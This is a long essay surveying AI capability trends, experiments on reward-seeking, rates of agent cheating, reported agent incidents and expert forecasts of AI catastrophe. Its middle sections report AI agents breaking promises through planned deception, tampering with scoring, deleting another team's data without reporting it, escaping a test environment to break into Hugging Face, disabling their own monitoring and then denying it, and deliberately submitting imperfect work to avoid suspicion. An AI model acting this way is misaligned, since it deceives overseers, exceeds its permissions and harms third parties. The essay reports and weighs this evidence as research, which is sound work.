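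By May 2026 the best models were doing so well that METR called any time horizon measured above 16 hours unreliable, and it later added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Another year at that pace would increase them tenfold, to nearly seven working weeks.

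Forecasters who follow these figures closely have struggled to predict them. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, expected about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after another model reached about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. The November figure is close to her January forecast, although METR measured it on a different set of tasks.

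Two reanalyses tested how reliable the measure is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on LessWrong, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady exponential trend in task length therefore need not mean steady growth in ability.

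METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are mainly self-contained problems in programming, machine learning and computer security, with answers that a computer can check. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

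*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares such trends with figures from inside AI companies. An extrapolation of METR's results implies that by September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work, which works out at about 12 minutes.

The gap is much smaller at lower reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. This puts the 50 per cent horizon at roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Some of the tasks researchers give agents may also be impossible or badly described, which would make 80 per cent reliability very hard to reach however good the agents were. Naam is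 right that test results exaggerate what AI can do in an office, but OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement.

### What do the mathematical results add?

Mathematics tests reasoning severely because a proof has to be right at every step. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Alexander also cites a later OpenAI model's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each.

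Gebru and Bender argue in *主張：「超知能」近づく？* ("Opinion: Is 'Superintelligence' Approaching?") that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they seemed. But a proof that combines known methods can still be a great achievement, and mathematicians had tried to settle Erdős's conjecture for 80 years.

These results show that language models can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. They don't establish that superintelligence is close, because a superintelligence would also have to surpass people at work that nobody can check quickly, such as choosing which research to pursue. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works best when the grader can recognize a right answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration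 on several measures since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Many forecasts of superintelligence assume that AI systems will help to build better ones, which will then help even more. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), the management scholar Mohamed El Louadi reviewed the evidence for this and found none. He argued that people had made every important design advance, that progress showed no sign of accelerating, and that research was bringing diminishing returns. Spending on research and development had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, yet the annual gain on a test called MMLU had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

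The last argument was already weak when El Louadi made it. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with a maximum score of 100, and the best models were scoring around 90, so no amount of spending could have produced another gain of 16 points.

Later evidence has superseded the claim about acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

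El Louadi's narrower claim still holds. Nobody has shown an AI system that improves itself repeatedly without people choosing the aims and supplying the computers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects such a system to be very dangerous, thinks it may be less than a year away. But he calls this a naive extrapolation and accepts that the estimates may be wrong or obstacles may appear (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

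### Do models follow their developers or their graders?

As with the assistant trained on customers' ratings, a model that scores well in reinforcement learning may be doing what its developers want or only what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, found a way to tell which by changing what a model believed about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changed to match.

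Researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other was taught that the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders want the task finished at all costs. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developers, and the second if it follows its grader.

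The researchers used versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved early and late in a training run that did not include safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool, when keeping the promise meant failing the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
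|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break a promise, and multiplied the odds for the late version by nearly 70. In one example the researchers selected, the late version described its plan as "explicit deception" in its written reasoning and then carried it out. A second test, in which a model could falsify figures in a report, produced a similar pattern.

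Højmark and colleagues also tested choices with no moral weight, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leaders, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the invented documents.

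The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, OpenAI's leaders or users. It correctly identified the first two, but on three of the four tests it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users leaned towards the grader. The method also gave very different results for two models that had learned to cheat. On one coding choice, learning to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

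This is good evidence for the premise that training can instil something other than what developers intend. It is much weaker evidence that models will seek power, because a model could aim for its grader's approval without having any other goal. The experiment also doesn't show how the released versions of o3 would have behaved, since those had gone through safety training.

### How often do agents cheat?

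In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which each agent attempts every version of a scenario five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

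| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate in the table is almost 80 times the lowest, and rates vary widely even among Google's models. Cheating is therefore not an inevitable result of making models more capable. But a rate of 0.8 per cent would still mean about eight cases per 1,000 tasks if real work gave models the same opportunities to cheat as the tests.

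Other tests have been less encouraging. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on computer security tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

Cheating can also spread when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work would count if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated.

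After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. Among agents that had seen a successful cheat, 70 per cent later cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. Companies increasingly use agents in groups, so a low rate of cheating among agents working alone may not be enough.

### What has gone wrong outside the tests?

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. One was the breach of the Australian Medicare portal. Korman notes that officials took the portal offline and moved its data to the government's open data site. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

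In July, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to find the answers to a computer security test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) add in *AISN #79* that the agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack.

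In October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that the company suggested the cause might be a harmless kind of over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Ordinary users have reported many smaller problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI system sorted them by type and severity, rating about 79 per cent as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks went well, so they show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

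### Engineering faults or early warnings?

An optimist can see all this as ordinary engineering. Researchers found the faults, companies published many of them, and some developers now make models that rarely cheat in tests. None of the published incidents came close to a catastrophe. Gebru and Bender regard the break-ins as security failures, and argue that talk of "rogue" models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. The evidence also supports Barak's expectation that people would get some warning from weaker systems.

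Pessimists point out that the agents took serious actions in pursuit of trivial aims. Nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face, but breaking into the company was a useful step towards a good score. This resembles what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the worry that such behaviour will matter more when the stakes are higher.

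Pessimists also doubt that fixes for present models will work on stronger ones, since training may only teach a model to hide its faults. Højmark and colleagues note that a model that does whatever its grader rewards could do very well in safety tests. They found that GPT-5.5 recognized one of their setups as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. They also cite Anthropic's account of a model that obtained the answers to a task without permission and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

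That last case counts against El Louadi's claim that the known faults of AI models are statistical errors with no sign of strategy. He also wrote that rates of catastrophic failure had fallen by orders of magnitude every year, but gave no figures. Gray Swan's results show that some models cheat far less than others, but they do not show a yearly trend, and everyday cheating is not catastrophic failure. El Louadi is right that nobody has observed a lethal case of misalignment.

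The evidence so far fits Bostrom's view better than Yudkowsky's. Bostrom holds that training may go wrong, while Yudkowsky holds that it practically always will. A pessimist can answer that the decisive failures would come only from systems strong enough to hide them. That may be correct, but it means good behaviour by present models can do little to change a pessimist's mind.

Researchers could learn more by repeating the o3 experiment before and after safety training, on a series of increasingly capable models. The optimists' reading would become much more likely if safety training made models keep their promises whatever they believed about the grader, and if the same methods kept working as models improved. The pessimists would have the better case if models did well in recognizable tests but still broke their promises when they believed the grader would reward it, and if the gap widened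 in stronger models. Incident records could also help if companies published how many tasks their agents attempt and how many go wrong. A falling rate of serious incidents, as agents take on harder work with less supervision, would favour the optimists. The pessimists' case would be stronger if agents behaved worse in real use than in tests, or if faults that developers thought they had removed came back in forms that were harder to detect.

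## How likely do forecasters think catastrophe is, and why do they disagree?

Nobody can calculate the chance of human extinction from tests on present AI models, so estimates rely on judgement. The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at about one in six, and broke it down by cause.

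| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with human ones | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural causes together | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord warned that these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. He based his estimate for natural causes on fossils, craters and past eruptions, but he had no such record for AI. In a 2020 interview he explained the AI estimate as the product of two guesses. He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20 per cent chance that they would then lose control of their future. The result, 10 per cent, is more than half of his total, so a reader who rejects either guess will reach a very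 different one.

### The tournament of 2022

The US-based Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and similar subjects. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined, and the full report gives those for AI and nuclear war.

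| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.4% | 3% |

The groups' estimates differed by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe and about six for AI catastrophe. Individuals differed much more. Even without the highest and lowest 5 per cent of answers, estimates of extinction from AI ranged from less than one in a million to 37 per cent.

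The organizers put people in teams and offered prizes for accuracy and persuasive arguments. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, they hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead everyone towards the same predictions, but few people changed their minds. A prize can't reward a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect it. For distant questions, the organizers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. This encouraged participants to think carefully about what others believed, but only indirectly to get the risk right.

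### What do AI researchers think?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four surveys of researchers who publish at major AI conferences, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The latest dates from 2024, but its results came out in September 2026. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that it covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no ties to AI companies. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of most of its power. Alexander uses this to argue that warnings about AI are not a marketing trick, and the result counts against that theory.

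The percentage is harder to interpret because small changes of wording have large effects. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 participants, the researchers asked different people different versions of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the question was about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Another version asked only about cases in which people could not control AI, and the median rose to 10 per cent, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it.

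Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 per cent of the 2023 respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 2024 result is therefore only weak evidence that researchers have become more worried.

Forecasts of AI progress have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers in 2023 saw a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When Grace and her colleagues asked about machines that could take over every occupation, the median date was 2116. The two achievements are nearly the same, but the dates are 69 years apart.

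Most researchers invited to take part in the 2023 survey did not reply, and those who were worried may have been more willing to respond. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer, and 40 per cent of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, the true share would be only about 20 per cent. That would still leave one researcher in five with an estimate that most people would find alarming.

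Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that asking for such probabilities promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Another group of researchers avoided this by asking an open question. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the worries in the thousands of answers were mostly varied, immediate and social, with little about extinction. An open question shows which dangers people think of first, so someone who believes AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity could still answer with misinformation or job losses. The two surveys therefore don't contradict each other.

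Who is asked affects the answer even more than the wording does. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the 2023 question. They had chosen to attend, so they were hardly typical of other people, and their median response was in the 40 to 60 per cent range.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known individuals that range from below 0.01 per cent, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yudkowsky's is above 95 per cent. Such lists are misleading because they mix estimates for different events and periods. Christiano is listed at 46 per cent, the chance he gave in a 2023 post that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20 per cent.

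The same confusion affects more recent warnings. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, saw a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His warning could be more urgent than the other two, although it gives no probability.

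### Eight weeks of argument

After its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, summarizes their 2024 report on the project. The researchers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the researchers found through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

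For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe is broader because it also includes a permanent tyranny over a large and prosperous population.

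| Median estimate of the risk by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the greater attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The two groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap.

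The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, while several more years without one would reassure the concerned group. But the researchers calculated that, on average, the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of participants' forecasts by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

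Evidence could still change some people's minds. The researchers give the example of a person who puts the risk at 25 per cent and finds a question with a 20 per cent chance of being answered "yes". A "yes" would lower the person's estimate to 6.2 per cent, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7 per cent, so the answer that would change the estimate more is also the less likely one. The researchers add that if one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

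The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' most useful questions were mostly about whether researchers would make progress on alignment. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations, such as an AI that sought power and did harm, or the development of new lethal technologies. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term effect on the economy or from most advances in its abilities. AI's mathematical results and longer tasks in 2026 should therefore have changed their views less than the incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers. Those incidents were closer to the demonstrations the sceptics wanted, though they did not show an AI that could spread on its own and resist shutdown.

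Both groups also found it informative whether other people in their own camp would change their minds. Being swayed by them can be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something. It could also be conformity, and the study could not separate the two.

Expectations about the longer run explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work, with median probabilities of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned. But they disagreed about what would follow. The researchers asked when AI would dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other animals in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

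When the researchers extended the period to a thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery, the medians were 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. The gap between the groups narrowed from about 20 percentage points to 10, though nobody can tell how much of this came from the longer period and how much from counting more kinds of disaster. Many of the sceptics clearly expected serious trouble from AI eventually, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

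The sceptics expected that killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. Compared with the concerned group, they also expected that AI systems would less often develop goals leading to extinction and that society would respond better to the danger. The two groups disagreed partly because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the arrival of humans on new continents, where many large mammals died out soon afterwards. Both starting points are reasonable, and in eight weeks of argument neither side found a way to show that its own was the right one.

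The study involved only 22 people, and it compared superforecasters recruited as sceptics with experts recruited because they were worried, so it can't show whether expertise makes people more concerned or whether concerned people become experts. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the version published in *Risk Analysis*, presents the project as an exploration of the limits of this method.

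### Whose forecasts have done better?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were answered within months or a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025.

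Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so than the experts. They were asked when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025. Across this question and three others about AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

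These results count against the sceptics' assumption of slow change, at least for AI's abilities, but they are weaker evidence about extinction. All four questions concerned the same burst of progress, so they are not fully independent tests. The institute also found no clear connection between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Being right about exam scores in 2025 doesn't show that a forecaster is right about whether a more capable machine would try to harm anyone.

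The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has tracked forecasts since 2025. Its questions have mainly covered progress and social effects, so its published results do not replace the tournament's estimates of extinction, but they show how divided experts remain. In 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. An OpenAI model solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 2026.

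Forecasts of AI's importance have since risen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, participants rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

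Superforecasters on this panel are no longer more cautious about AI's abilities than the experts. Assuming AI outdoes top professionals at nearly all non-physical work this century, their median date for it is 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. Both groups still underestimated the pace. They expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete tasks of about 3.5 hours with 80 per cent reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

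Summaries of such panels also need careful reading. *Introducing LEAP*, from November 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. A commenter objected that this misreported the answers, since the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. Such a share is not a probability of rapid progress, because an expert could be certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" and therefore certain that most will choose something else.

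### Multiplying the premises

Some forecasters split the danger into steps to make their reasoning clearer. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true. The table compares his figures with two invented sets, one for a sceptic and one for a pessimist.

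| Premise | Sceptic (invented) | Carlsmith | Pessimist (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts with advanced skill | 50% | 65% | 95% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 30% | 65% | 90% |
| They end up disempowering all of humanity | 10% | 40% | 80% |
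| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **0.08%** | **5%** | **49%** |

The sceptic's result is about 600 times smaller than the pessimist's, although their probabilities for any single premise differ by no more than a factor of eight. They differ most on how hard alignment is and whether AI could overcome everyone, which were also among the main disagreements in the adversarial collaboration. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10 per cent.

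Multiplying is correct only if each figure is estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened, which is hard to do. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican presidential candidate. With a 50 per cent chance at each, Trump would have had an overall chance of only about 2 per cent. He won the nomination the following year. Surviving the first three stages would have shown that he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so his chances at the later ones should have been better than even.

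Yudkowsky uses this case to warn against the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. One surprising result can't prove that a 2 per cent forecast was wrong, but the warning is sound. An AI able to deceive its developers, for example, would probably also be better at defeating other safeguards, so someone who estimates each step separately and multiplies the results will get too low a probability. The result can also be too high, since an early disaster that left people alive might make them much more careful at the next step.

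Rosenberg and colleagues give a similar warning about their own cruxes. If evaluators find an AI that seeks power, it is also more likely that AI can build and release other AI systems without help, so forecasters should not treat the two findings as independent evidence. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to account for such connections by asking experts to build branching sets of questions, in which the probability of each event depends on the earlier answers. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, though the experts still have to estimate the probabilities.

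### Are the numbers more than moods?

Alexander puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 25 to 30 per cent. Robbins quotes Pinker's reply that such figures are "moods with decimal points". The surveys give Pinker some support, because their estimates doubled when the question became narrower, which would not happen with a reliable measurement of risk. Christiano has admitted that he might say 50 per cent one day and 33 or 66 per cent the next.

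But a probability can express a person's confidence and still be tested. If someone makes a hundred forecasts at 70 per cent, about 70 should come true. Superforecasters do well on this kind of test, and Pinker praises the research on them in *Enlightenment Now*. His stronger objection is that this success may not carry over to distant and unprecedented events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who discovered the superforecasters and worked on both of the institute's projects, found in earlier research that experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years ahead, and 2100 is more than seventy years away.

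Defenders of these estimates reply that decisions require a view of the risk, even an unstated one. Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune that the chance of AI causing human extinction is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Yet in 2023 she signed a statement that the world should take this risk as seriously as nuclear war. Signing it would make little sense if she thought the chance was one in a billion, so her position implies a rough estimate.

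Decisions rarely require a precise estimate of the risk. Suppose a safety rule is worth adopting if the risk is above 1 per cent. People who believe the risk is 5, 20 or 50 per cent should all support the rule, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. The disagreement between the sceptics, at 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group, at 20 per cent, does matter because it would lead to different choices. To choose correctly, we only need to know whether the risk is above 1 per cent, but the surveys can't establish whether it is.

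Karger, who helped to run both of the institute's projects, offers a more modest defence in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that disagreements in a complicated policy debate are much harder to discuss without a common set of probabilities. He compares such forecasts to surveys of expected inflation, which have tracked economists' views since the 1960s. The comparison is imperfect because economists soon learn what inflation turned out to be. But it suggests a use for the forecasts that Pinker could accept, since they describe people's disagreements far better than they measure the danger. "AI is risky" could mean 0.1 per cent to one person and 50 per cent to another, and they can see that they disagree only if they give numbers.

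## Can human institutions manage new dangers in time?

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project gave low estimates of the risk from AI partly because they expected society to respond well once the danger became clear. Pinker expects much the same, because people have often noticed problems and changed what they were doing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept that this often works, but they think it requires a first failure that people survive, enough time to respond, and actors who are not racing one another. Four attempts to manage a global danger show how often these conditions have held.

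| Danger | Warning | Main international response | Delay | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the ozone layer | Chemists' paper, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years | Use of the controlled chemicals down about 99%; ozone slowly recovering |
| Smallpox | Known for centuries; vaccine from 1796 | World Health Organization (WHO) campaign, 1959 | 163 years after the vaccine | No natural case since 1977 |
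| Nuclear arsenals | Physicists' report, 1945 | First treaty to require cuts, 1987 | 42 years | More than 80% fewer warheads than in 1986, but New START has expired |
| Climate change | US National Academy of Sciences report, 1979 | UN climate convention, 1992 | 13 years | Fossil-fuel emissions about two-thirds higher than in 1990 |

### The ozone layer and smallpox

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers kept finding other uses for them. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

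Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which gave them an economic reason to join, and every member of the United Nations eventually did. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

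The response to ozone depletion is probably Pinker's best case. Governments acted on a scientific forecast while some of the science was still uncertain, and they tightened the rules as they learned more. But they were also lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his 1995 lecture that industry might have used bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently, in place of chlorine. He thought a catastrophic ozone hole could then have opened everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s, before anyone was prepared.

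Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, although a vaccine had existed since 1796. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958, and WHO adopted the idea a year later but gave it little money until 1967. Health workers then found that they could stop the disease by finding each new case and vaccinating the people around it, without having to vaccinate everyone. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The intensified campaign cost about $300 million, and it succeeded with Soviet vaccine and an American director during the Cold War.

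Although the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to eradicate smallpox, the Soviet military was still producing it as a weapon after the disease had gone, according to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Eradication also took so long that hundreds of millions of people died first. Humanity survived the delay only because smallpox never threatened to kill everyone.

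### Nuclear weapons and the climate

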